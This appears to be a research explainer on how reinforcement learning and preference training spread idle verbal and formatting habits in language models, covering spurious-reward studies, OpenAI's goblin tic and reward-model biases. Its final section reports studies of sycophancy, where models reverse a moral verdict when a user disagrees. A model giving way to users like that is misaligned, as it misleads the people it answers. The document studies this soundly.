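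| Model | Ordinary batches (%) | Grouped and balanced batches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain was in a model whose ordinary training had collapsed, so part of that gain may reflect greater stability in general. The scores measure mathematical ability, not verbal habits, and they support the cancellation hypothesis only indirectly.

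Reusing completions for several updates also causes trouble, because if the phrase happened to appear mostly in correct answers, that coincidence counts several times instead of being diluted by fresh samples. *ReCo* (2026) points out that GRPO also multiplies a token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, which favours tokens whose probability has already risen. For a token that has gone from 10% to 12%, the push on the log-odds grows from 0.90 to about 1.06. Above 50% the effect reverses, because the token has less room to rise. In a small trial by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, reusing samples lowered the accuracy of plain GRPO by 5.9 percentage points for the same number of generated tokens.

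GRPO uses clipping to keep repeated updates from going too far. Typically, a correct answer stops pushing up a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because it would need a probability of 108%. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that are already common, and some researchers have used this asymmetry to explain why certain models improve under random rewards. A matching limit for wrong answers partly offsets the effect, so clipping does not favour common tokens in every case.

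A trainer can make credit depend on length even when the reward does not. In the version of GRPO that Yu and colleagues describe, the trainer divides each completion's credit by its number of tokens. Suppose an attempt has already gone wrong after 1,000 tokens, and the model may or may not add 1,000 tokens of pointless double-checking. With the padding, each token gets half as much blame. Wrong answers with padding make padding less likely, and wrong answers without it make padding more likely, but the first effect is only half as strong, so on average the padding grows. In attempts that are bound to succeed, the same division works against padding. If correct and wrong answers are otherwise alike, the two effects cancel over a group, but a model that can tell a hopeless attempt from a promising one can learn to pad the hopeless ones, and this useless habit then grows systematically. Later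 versions of the method, such as Dr. GRPO and DAPO, avoid dividing by each answer's own length. Longer texts then have more influence in total, as *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes for training on human preferences, but each choice within them carries the same weight as a choice in a shorter text.

The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also make a common habit more common when it contributes nothing. The most widely used optimiser, Adam, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A parameter that affects only an idle habit receives only noise, and Adam can enlarge that noise into steps of ordinary size. Cheng and colleagues show that Adam's first step depends almost entirely on whether the gradient is positive or negative. If an idle phrase has a 90% chance of appearing and the update is based on one rewarded text,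 the push is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. But if only the sign counts, the phrase gets nine steps up for every equal step down, so it becomes more common. Large batches weaken this bias because their total push is more evenly distributed around zero. Adam's later steps also weaken it because they preserve more of the difference between large and small pushes.

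### Habits that travel together

Shared parameters are probably the most important departure from the ideal, because they can strengthen a habit that does nothing, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Suppose one parameter makes a model more likely both to check its arithmetic and to write "Let's unpack this." The model checks half the time, and checking raises its chance of success from 50% to 90%. The expected push on that parameter is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 from the checking and zero from the phrase. If the parameter moves by 0.1, the log-odds of both habits rise by 0.1, and a phrase that appeared in 50% of completions now appears in 52.5%.

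Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, when a gene with no effect spreads because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome. The spillover that Cheng and colleagues measured could work this way within a text. A model might write "wait" sometimes before a real correction and sometimes as a mannerism. If it is equally uncertain about the word in both cases, rewarding the useful occurrences will tend to make the idle ones more likely too.

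Hitchhiking differs from Skinner's mechanism because it depends on how the network connects the idle phrase to the useful step, not on the phrase being close to the reward or in the same completion as that step. Earlier training largely determines this connection. A phrase that shares no parameters with anything useful would not benefit, however many rewarded answers it appeared in. Since the connection already exists when training starts, separate runs from the same model should tend to strengthen the same phrase, whereas phrases strengthened by luck would tend to vary between runs.

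### A habit that the checker did not require

The claim that filler is "reinforced equally" is correct in that GRPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a completion by the same number, but it does not follow that filler becomes more common. Rewarded texts without a phrase offset those with it because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages zero, as Mishra and colleagues' derivation includes.

Singh and colleagues found a rough test of the two views. Their models normally put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command from mathematical writing. The checking program gave credit for a correct boxed answer, but if there was no box it accepted the last number in the text, so boxing had little effect on the reward. In some runs, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers, although training should have entrenched the habit if reward strengthened everything in a correct answer. By the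 end of one run, 81% of the answers were correct by this lenient standard, but only 0.4% were correct by a strict standard that required the box.

Singh and colleagues then trained models with the strict checker, so that reward depended on boxing the answer. The habit did not fade in any of 2,196 evaluations, and accuracy did not fall. Boxing had accompanied correct answers under both checkers, but only the strict one kept models from losing the habit.

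The test is imperfect. Boxing an answer takes a few extra tokens, and the length limit in some of the experiments cut off many completions, so dropping the box may have brought a small benefit. Singh and colleagues looked only for loss of the habit and would not have noticed if boxing became more frequent. Most evaluations under the lenient checker showed no drift. In the study with the most drift, it appeared in 49 of 408 evaluations.

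## What does a model learn when reward ignores what it wrote?

A trainer can score each completion by flipping a coin, giving 1 point for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the text says. This random reward is the closest counterpart in language-model training to Skinner's clock-driven hopper. Contingency is zero because the reward doesn't depend on any feature of the text, from a pet phrase to the correctness of the answer. Contiguity remains because the reward still follows whatever phrases and answer the completion contains. If a habit reliably grows under these conditions, it can't be because reward depended on it.

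Skinner's pigeons are an imperfect analogy for GRPO with random rewards. The pigeons got food at fixed intervals, so a pigeon lost nothing by preening between feedings. GRPO changes the model only when completions receive different rewards. If coin tosses set those rewards, GRPO makes the winning completions more likely and the losing ones less likely. A loss counts against everything in the completion, so random rewards can weaken a habit as easily as strengthen it.

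In theory, then, random reward should only make a model drift. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describe an analysis in which learning depends on a single number:

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong})$$

$J$ is ΔP with correctness as the behaviour. A model should learn more slowly as $J$ falls, drift when it reaches zero, and get worse when it is negative. Even a weak dependence of reward on correctness can be enough for a model to learn. In one study in the survey, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. The model learned nothing when they reversed the rewards on half of the questions.

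### Coin tosses that raised a test score

One model improved much more under random rewards than drift would explain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. It initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

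The probability of a random reward hardly mattered unless it was zero, in which case the model did not change. Shao and colleagues tried 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.1%, a group of eight completions would contain no rewarded completion 99.2% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it, but GRPO would give a single rewarded completion a large advantage.

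As Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose under random reward, it also wrote code more often. The model often answers a problem by writing a short Python program, and because it can't run the program, it writes the output itself. Before training, 65.0% of its answers contained such code, and the figure gradually rose to as much as 95.6%. The reward did not depend on code, so at first sight this looks like a superstition.

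But this habit was useful. The model got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. If those rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would have added about 10 points to the score, nearly half of the gain. The model might have used code mainly on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python". The score rose by 15.0 points without any training. Much of the apparent learning from coin-toss rewards was therefore greater use of a skill the model already had.

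Most other models had no such ability for training to bring out. Versions of Llama, from Meta, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from rewards unrelated to correctness, and some got worse. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, although it was right only 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it. Rewarding correct answers made it write code less often, but random rewards did not. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only when its answer contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, the word appeared in more than 99% of answers, a far faster increase than with random rewards.

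### Clipping, memory or strength

Rewarding completions by coin toss helped Qwen. Most of the rewarded completions were correct, but Shao and colleagues point out that this can't be the reason, since most of the unrewarded ones were correct too.

They proposed clipping as the cause. Clipping, a limit on repeated updates, never stops a very common token from becoming more probable, but it stops unlucky updates from lowering the token's probability too far, so common tokens can gain on balance even when the tosses are fair. This is the main explanation in the 2026 revision of the paper.

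Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by disabling it or arranging the batches so that it never took effect. Code use no longer rose as it had, and random rewards produced no robust improvement in 650 steps. But the runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events), and some improved a great deal. Clipping may have made the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

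In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's output less varied, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random reward in Llama and Alibaba's QwQ, and suggest that a model's strength matters. When seven of eight completions are correct, random reward can reinforce only one mistake, compared with six when only two are correct.

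This could explain why random reward does less damage to a strong model. It less easily explains how random reward could improve one, because the model's correct answers still go unrewarded half the time.

A third possibility is that Qwen had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the full question. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newly released set, so it had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and proposes that random reward switches the model's internal process from working problems out to retrieving stored answers.

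Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse when its prompt was in the usual chat format, which it had not been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model already reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of such studies, that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. Shao and colleagues also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's score considerably.

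### The same tosses for two learners

The explanations are hard to separate because a stronger model also writes different completions, so the coin flips reward different text. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of pre-training, which uses mainly web text. The other came from shortly afterwards, 5 billion tokens into mid-training, which uses more selective material, including school mathematics.

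Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues tossed a coin for every answer, then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same tosses. They did this 16 times with each checkpoint's answers and tested the results on 200 other problems:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score (%) | Average change (points) | Best final score (%) |
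| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Both learners were trained on the same rewarded mistakes, so the number of accidentally rewarded mistakes can't explain why they responded differently. Clipping can't explain it either, because this training didn't use it. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation because a program generated the problems, although the later checkpoint had probably been trained on similar ones.

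The difference must lie in the learners. As Staddon and Simmelhag argued about the white mice, without selection the outcome reflects what was there at the start. Mao and colleagues' experiment supports this more strongly, because even the accidents were identical.

However, the averages can mislead because a few very successful runs account for much of them. When both checkpoints learned from the pre-training checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained more in 6 of the 16 pairs and less in 9. The difference that remained significant after statistical correction was in the size of the change, up or down, which was larger for the mid-training checkpoint in 13 of the 16 pairs.

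The scoring was also misleading for the pre-training checkpoint. After answering a problem, this checkpoint often invented another, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented problem as the answer. Counting only the text before the invented problem raised the checkpoint's starting score from 2.5% to 41.5%. By that measure, the two checkpoints still responded differently to training. The pre-training checkpoint fell to an average of 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it learned from, while the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39%.

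### Does the model need to know the task?

Mao and colleagues also tested what a prompt has to contain for random reward to have an effect. They took the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and replaced the training problems with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the labels "Question" and "Answer", and in the other, the whole prompt was random. They ran each version 32 times.

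With the instruction, one run reached 68.5% and half of the runs changed by more than 10 points. Without it, no run changed that much, and all recorded scores lay between 14.5% and 23%. Asking for mathematics presumably makes the model attempt some even when there is no problem to solve, and the coin-flip reward then strengthens or weakens those attempts. Meaningless prompts produce text that has little to do with arithmetic, so rewarding it hardly affects the test score.

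The instruction made large changes more common, but it is less clear that it made improvement more likely. Of the 32 runs with the instruction, four gained more than 10 points and eight ended at 5% or below, and the average score across all 32 fell to 17.5%. No run without the instruction gained more than 10 points, but this difference could be due to chance.

The choice of real training prompts also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave completions random rewards between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but when trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

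Both kinds of training harmed OLMo 3, a newer model than the one Mao and colleagues used. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, one version fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions stayed nearly the same. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed.

Clay and colleagues suggest that repeating a few similar prompts strengthens a model's existing habits on those prompts, while a broad mixture weakens its habits in general. The first claim fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. A model that already gets 86% of school problems right should benefit from becoming more committed to its usual answers, unless it was usually wrong on the harder or different problems used in training. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that stronger models are protected from random reward. The two sets of prompts differed in both number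 and subject, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

### Do the tosses create different habits?

Skinner's explanation predicts that accidental rewards will lead similar animals to learn different behaviors. Random reward can also make copies of the same model diverge. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the early mid-training checkpoint eight times, with new answers and new random rewards each time. The checkpoint started at 13.5%, and the eight runs ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%. When they rewarded correct answers instead, luck made almost no difference to the final score, and all four runs ended between 98.5% and 100%.

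The differences between runs support part of Skinner's account. Rewards unrelated to behaviour can make identical learners behave very differently. The starting model determines what kinds of changes are possible, and the random rewards influence which of them happen in a particular run.

Random rewards can keep changing a model, and the runs don't show a habit that grows steadily and then lasts. In the urn that illustrated Skinner's account, by contrast, early draws matter most because each new handful of balls changes the shares less than the one before. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested, 35 of 96 random-reward runs scored at least 50% at one of the regular tests, but only 15 still scored that high at the end. Skinner's hopping bird also lost its ritual, although only after a period without food.

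Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to training a pigeon and then feeding it regardless of what it does. They rewarded correct answers for the first 50 steps, then assigned rewards by coin toss for the remaining 450. Three of five runs ended at 90.5%, 62% and 54%. The other two had reached 90.5% and 78.5% by step 100 but finished at 3% and 1%. Five comparable runs with coin tosses from the start all ended at 16% or below, so the early training probably helped, though five runs are too few to be sure.

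Free food seems to have maintained a trained movement in Eldridge and colleagues' pigeons, since the movement faded once the food stopped. A model, by contrast, keeps what it has learned when training stops, because its parameters no longer change. The two runs that collapsed lost their ability because the random updates continued.

### How a fair coin can change the average

Chance explains why runs differ, but it doesn't so easily explain a change that appears in most runs, such as Qwen's growing use of code. Mao and colleagues point out that the effects of random rewards need not cancel out, because updates that average zero can still change average behaviour.

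Take a habit that appears in 90% of completions, and suppose that luck moves its log-odds by 1, up in half of the runs and down in the other half. In the lucky runs the habit rises to 96.1%, and in the unlucky ones it falls to 76.8%. The average is now 86.4%, because a habit that is already common has more room to fall than to rise. For small random changes of typical size $\sigma$ in the log-odds, the average change in the habit's probability $p$ is roughly

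$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

Random reward should tend to make habits that appear more than half the time less common and rarer habits more common. This fits the general loosening that Clay and colleagues saw with broad prompts.

Qwen's use of code instead rose from 65% to over 90%, so something else must have caused the increase. Clipping could have caused it, as could the optimiser's amplification of small, frequent updates. Code use may also have risen because it shared parameters with another behaviour that was becoming more common. None of these explanations requires the random reward to have favoured code.

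### When a better score is a change of style

Most of these studies measure accuracy, which is only an indirect guide to a model's stylistic habits. Shao and colleagues' count of answers containing "python" is a rare exception. But that habit is a way of solving problems, so we can infer little from it about what would happen to a phrase that doesn't help solve them.

Style can also affect the accuracy score. Mao and colleagues' prompts asked the model to put its final answer on a separate line after four hash signs, but their main scoring program also accepted other formats. When they accepted only the requested format, all 15 random-reward runs that had ended at 50% or above fell below 50%, and most of those fell to zero. One model correctly calculated that a customer should get $60 in change, but gave the answer in an ordinary sentence. A model can therefore improve at arithmetic while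 losing the requested format, or appear to improve because it has stopped adding invented questions after its answers.

The hash signs are the closest thing in these experiments to one of Skinner's rituals. The coin-flip reward did not depend on them, and the main scoring program could mark an answer correct without them. Before training, 93.5% of the early mid-training checkpoint's answers had either the hash signs or a box around the result. Four of the eight random-reward runs from this checkpoint ended with scores above 50%. The marker appeared in every answer in one of these runs, in about half the answers in another, and in none in the other two. The run that used it about half the time scored 77%, and one of the two that had stopped using it scored 77.5%.

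Averaged over the 16 repetitions of the identical-tosses experiment, the share of this checkpoint's answers with a marker or a box fell to about half. Random changes should make a very common habit less common. The variation between runs looks more like what happened with Skinner's birds, since copies of one model ended up with different habits that the reward had not required.

The tosses may have acted on the marker directly, if answers without it happened to win more often in the runs that dropped it. They could also have affected it indirectly, through shared parameters, by changing how the model did arithmetic or when it stopped writing. Mao and colleagues report the marker separately only for runs that ended with high scores, so the other runs from the same checkpoint may have followed a different pattern.

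## Where have models' verbal habits been traced to?

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions or patterns that have little to do with what the situation calls for. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

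OpenAI published its explanation in April 2026. The habit went through several stages, and reward played a different part in each.

### The goblins

The first increase, 175%, did not look alarming, because a word can rise that much by going from four answers in a million to eleven. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger rise, and OpenAI found that creature words were especially common among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

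This concentration is weak evidence about reward. Selecting Nerdy put an instruction to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" in front of the conversation, and a model might well mention more goblins under such an instruction even if no reward had favoured them. So OpenAI examined the training itself, using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It was higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

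If neither the words nor anything that came with them affected the score, we would expect outputs with the words to score higher in only about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher these outputs scored. Still, if its account is right, the word and the reward were correlated while the model was learning, so the model's mentions of goblins were not a superstition in the ordinary sense.

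### A rewarded word or a rewarded tone?

OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether the score depended on the word or on the playfulness around it. Suppose half of the answers are playful and get 8 points each, while the plain ones get 6. If goblins appear in 30% of the playful answers and 2% of the plain ones, answers with a goblin average 7.9 points and answers without one average 6.8, even though the word itself doesn't affect the score. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a different word, leaving the rest of the joke unchanged and scoring the answer again, but it has not reported doing so.

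The word could become more common whether the score favours a playful tone or the word itself. If training raises the share of playful answers in this example from 50% to 90%, the share of all answers that mention goblins rises from 16% to 27%. Goblins still appear in 30% of the playful answers, so the word has spread only because the tone has. If the score favours the word itself, that 30% should rise too.

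The published details are ambiguous. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the reward favoured whimsical creatures in general. But if a more whimsical tone were the whole explanation, "goblin" and "gremlin" should have risen by similar proportions, and after GPT-5.1 "goblin" rose more than three times as much. (People also use "gremlin" for a technical fault, so ordinary uses may have diluted its rise.)

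### How the habit reached other prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy score only to answers written under the Nerdy instruction. But during training, creature words such as "goblin" increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instruction. Those answers never received the score, so neither contiguity nor contingency can explain the increase there, which happened because the model had generalised the habit from one setting to others.

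We should expect a habit to increase by the same proportion in every setting if training changes something that all settings share. Suppose training adds 1.1 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin under every instruction, which triples the odds. A rate of 2% under the Nerdy instruction becomes 5.8%, and a rate of 0.02% elsewhere becomes 0.06%. Both rates roughly triple, but few people would notice the second increase.

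Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small models to mention goblins by imitation, without reward. They had one model write thousands of answers that mentioned a goblin, then trained models on those answers with a fixed instruction in front. They repeated this with 15 different instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", later mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that instruction and in 50.5% under other instructions, including one that told it not to talk about goblins.

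When a model was trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction, however, the habit mostly stayed under that instruction, where goblins were about 62 percentage points more common than under others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character which influences all the others it can adopt. In their account, training that resembles the default changes every character, while training under an unusual instruction mainly changes the character adopted under that instruction. As they predicted, habits tended to spread less when the instruction moved the model's internal activity further from its default.

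This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that mentions of goblins spread to answers given without the Nerdy instruction, because Zhao and colleagues measured spread in percentage points, whereas OpenAI reported relative increases. A word that goes from 0.01% of answers to 0.4% has risen by only 0.39 percentage points, but it is 40 times as common. Mentions of goblins also remained heavily concentrated in answers given under the Nerdy instruction.

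A model's earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. In one comparison, after goblin training under unusual instructions, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers given under those instructions and 0.4% of other answers. When the models had already received goblin training with no instruction, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. If a developer builds each model on the last, a habit could therefore spread more easily the second time.

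### Goblins in the teaching material

OpenAI also suspects that the tic spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen texts token by token, without a score. Developers often take these texts from earlier models. In OpenAI's account, training rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of its answers then became fine-tuning examples, which made the tic even more common. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

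Training a model on its own answers doesn't necessarily strengthen a habit. If a developer selects answers only for correctness, a word that doesn't affect correctness stays equally common on average, as in the earlier example of drift. But the word can become more common if answers produced in one setting are used as training examples for another. Suppose 8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary answers mention a goblin. A developer builds a new training set from one tenth Nerdy answers and nine tenths ordinary ones, leaving out the instruction that produced the Nerdy answers. Then 0.89% of the examples mention a goblin, about nine times the ordinary rate.

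A word can be selected without anyone favouring it. A developer might choose a text because it explains magnetism well, and that text might happen to contain the word "goblin". This stage most resembles Skinner's account, because the word is there by accident and the text was chosen for other reasons. But the word appears in so many texts only because an earlier reward favoured it or the tone around it.

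OpenAI has not reported how much reuse contributed. Fine-tuning the same model with and without the creature examples would test this directly. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy score may have affected it directly.

Other evidence supports parts of the loop. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites a finding that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output narrows its vocabulary and sentence structure more than its range of meanings. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists amplified stylistic quirks among the risks of training on model-written text, but treats this as a theoretical concern because researchers are still working out when it occurs.

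OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone, though removing an instruction doesn't undo what a model has learned. The filtering came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave Codex a written instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

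Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the spread during training by penalising any change in the model's answers when it had no special instruction. This cut Llama's goblin mentions under other instructions from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training instruction stayed above 60%.

The goblin references were unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for a noun. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that most habits that spread from one setting to another will be harder to spot, such as a shift in formatting or in how a model frames ambiguous questions. This suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has counted such cases.

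### From slight preferences to strong habits

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied one of these less conspicuous habits, formatting, under controlled conditions. They paired answers containing a list, bold type or an emoji with copies that lacked only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. In other data, people also tended to prefer answers with lists and bold type, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not share its preference for emojis.

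Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to produce a biased reward model. They removed all answers with the relevant format from a set of human-style comparisons that an AI model had scored. To what remained, they added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always the preferred one:

| Biased pairs added | Reward model favours the list (%) | Reward model favours bold type (%) |
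| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.14% | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.35% | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.70% | 77.5 | 88.0 |

The largest addition was at most about 500 pairs. In ordinary preference data, a bias of this size could easily go unnoticed.

They then used these reward models to train language models. A version of Llama wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs, then made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Llama already used many lists and a lot of bold type, and DPO increased both. Another version of Llama started with milder habits, which strengthened faster when it kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After 20,000 prompts, it was about as biased as a model trained on 60,000 prompts in a single round.

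The reward model without any added biased pairs also made lists more common, even though it scored the version with a list higher only 51% of the time. Lists may have spread because they accompanied something it did reward, such as thoroughness, and not because they were rewarded themselves. However, the 51% doesn't reflect the size of the score differences, so a few large ones could still have favoured lists.

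Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers to show that reward models favour jargon and vagueness more than people do. They then tried to remove such biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, flattery or another of the features they studied. Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with people less often, by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. Since changing the data changed the scores, the data must be at least part of the cause of the biases. The method overcorrected for flattery, where disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

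Reward can also weaken a verbal habit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained the same small model to write under two reward schemes. The model's score for repeated phrases started at 11.51. It rose to 13.58 under one scheme and fell to 7.52 under the other, which compared answers in pairs and introduced the grading criteria in stages.

### Did raters teach models to write "nuanced"?

Overused words are harder to trace to human preferences. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. One version had only its initial training, while the other had also been through fine-tuning and DPO. The second used "underscore" 29 times as often as the first, and "nuanced" 84 times as often. The figure for "nuanced" is imprecise because the first version used the word only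 once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the increase was real, since the second used it more than a hundred times.

To find out whether people prefer the words that language models overuse, Juzek and Ward had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They paired a version that had many of these words with one of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After discarding careless responses, they found that people picked the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

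A preference this slight can still have a considerable effect. In theory, if DPO runs to completion, it changes the odds of producing text A instead of text B as follows:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r_A - r_B$ is A's lead in score, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which takes the tenth power of the odds that people prefer A. A preference of 60%, or odds of 1.5, would multiply A's probability relative to B's by about 58, while a preference of 52.4% would multiply it by only 2.6.

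So the preference that Juzek and Ward measured is too small to explain increases of 29 or 84 times, at least at this setting. People were also choosing between whole abstracts that differed in several words, so each word's share of the preference must be smaller still. When only one abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", people chose that one only 46.6% of the time, which should have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. Real raters may have felt differently, especially before such words became known as signs of machine writing. The abstracts could also have differed in sentence structure or other ways that affected the choices.

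Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most likely source of the overuse, partly because they knew of no evidence that supervised fine-tuning contributes to it. More recent evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning can contribute.

### Habits older than the reward

Many verbal habits are common across models. *Antislop* (2025) compared the writing of 67 models with human writing and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on the list for all but one of the models (98.5%). Accidental pairings with reward are unlikely to have produced that agreement, because they should give different models different habits, as they did with Skinner's pigeons. The models may have learned from similar texts or from one another's output, or their developers may have rewarded similar things.

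Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found even stronger agreement in a simpler test. The 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word, and "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain these favourites. Of the 122 different words the models picked, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in English.

Parikh also examined saved copies of open models from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards the shared answers, and later training on preferences or rewards changed little. This suggests that the models learned the habit from the example texts, or that imitating the examples strengthened a tendency they already had. But the examples may have been written by a model that developed the habit through reward, as OpenAI believes happened with the goblins, so the finding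 doesn't establish where the habit began.

The initial training text is another possible source. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that models learned to write so many "not X but Y" sentences from marketing copy and motivational posts on the web, but it does not measure how common the pattern is there. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) examined several possible causes for the overuse of words like "delve" and found no evidence that the raw training text was responsible.

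The clearest case of a habit that predates reward is agreeing with the user, which people often blame on raters who enjoy agreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies from 30 models' training histories. They wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict than after a neutral remark. Most of the models already gave way before any fine-tuning or preference training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added texts with instructions and answers to its initial training. Later training typically changed the effect by about 11 points, in either direction.

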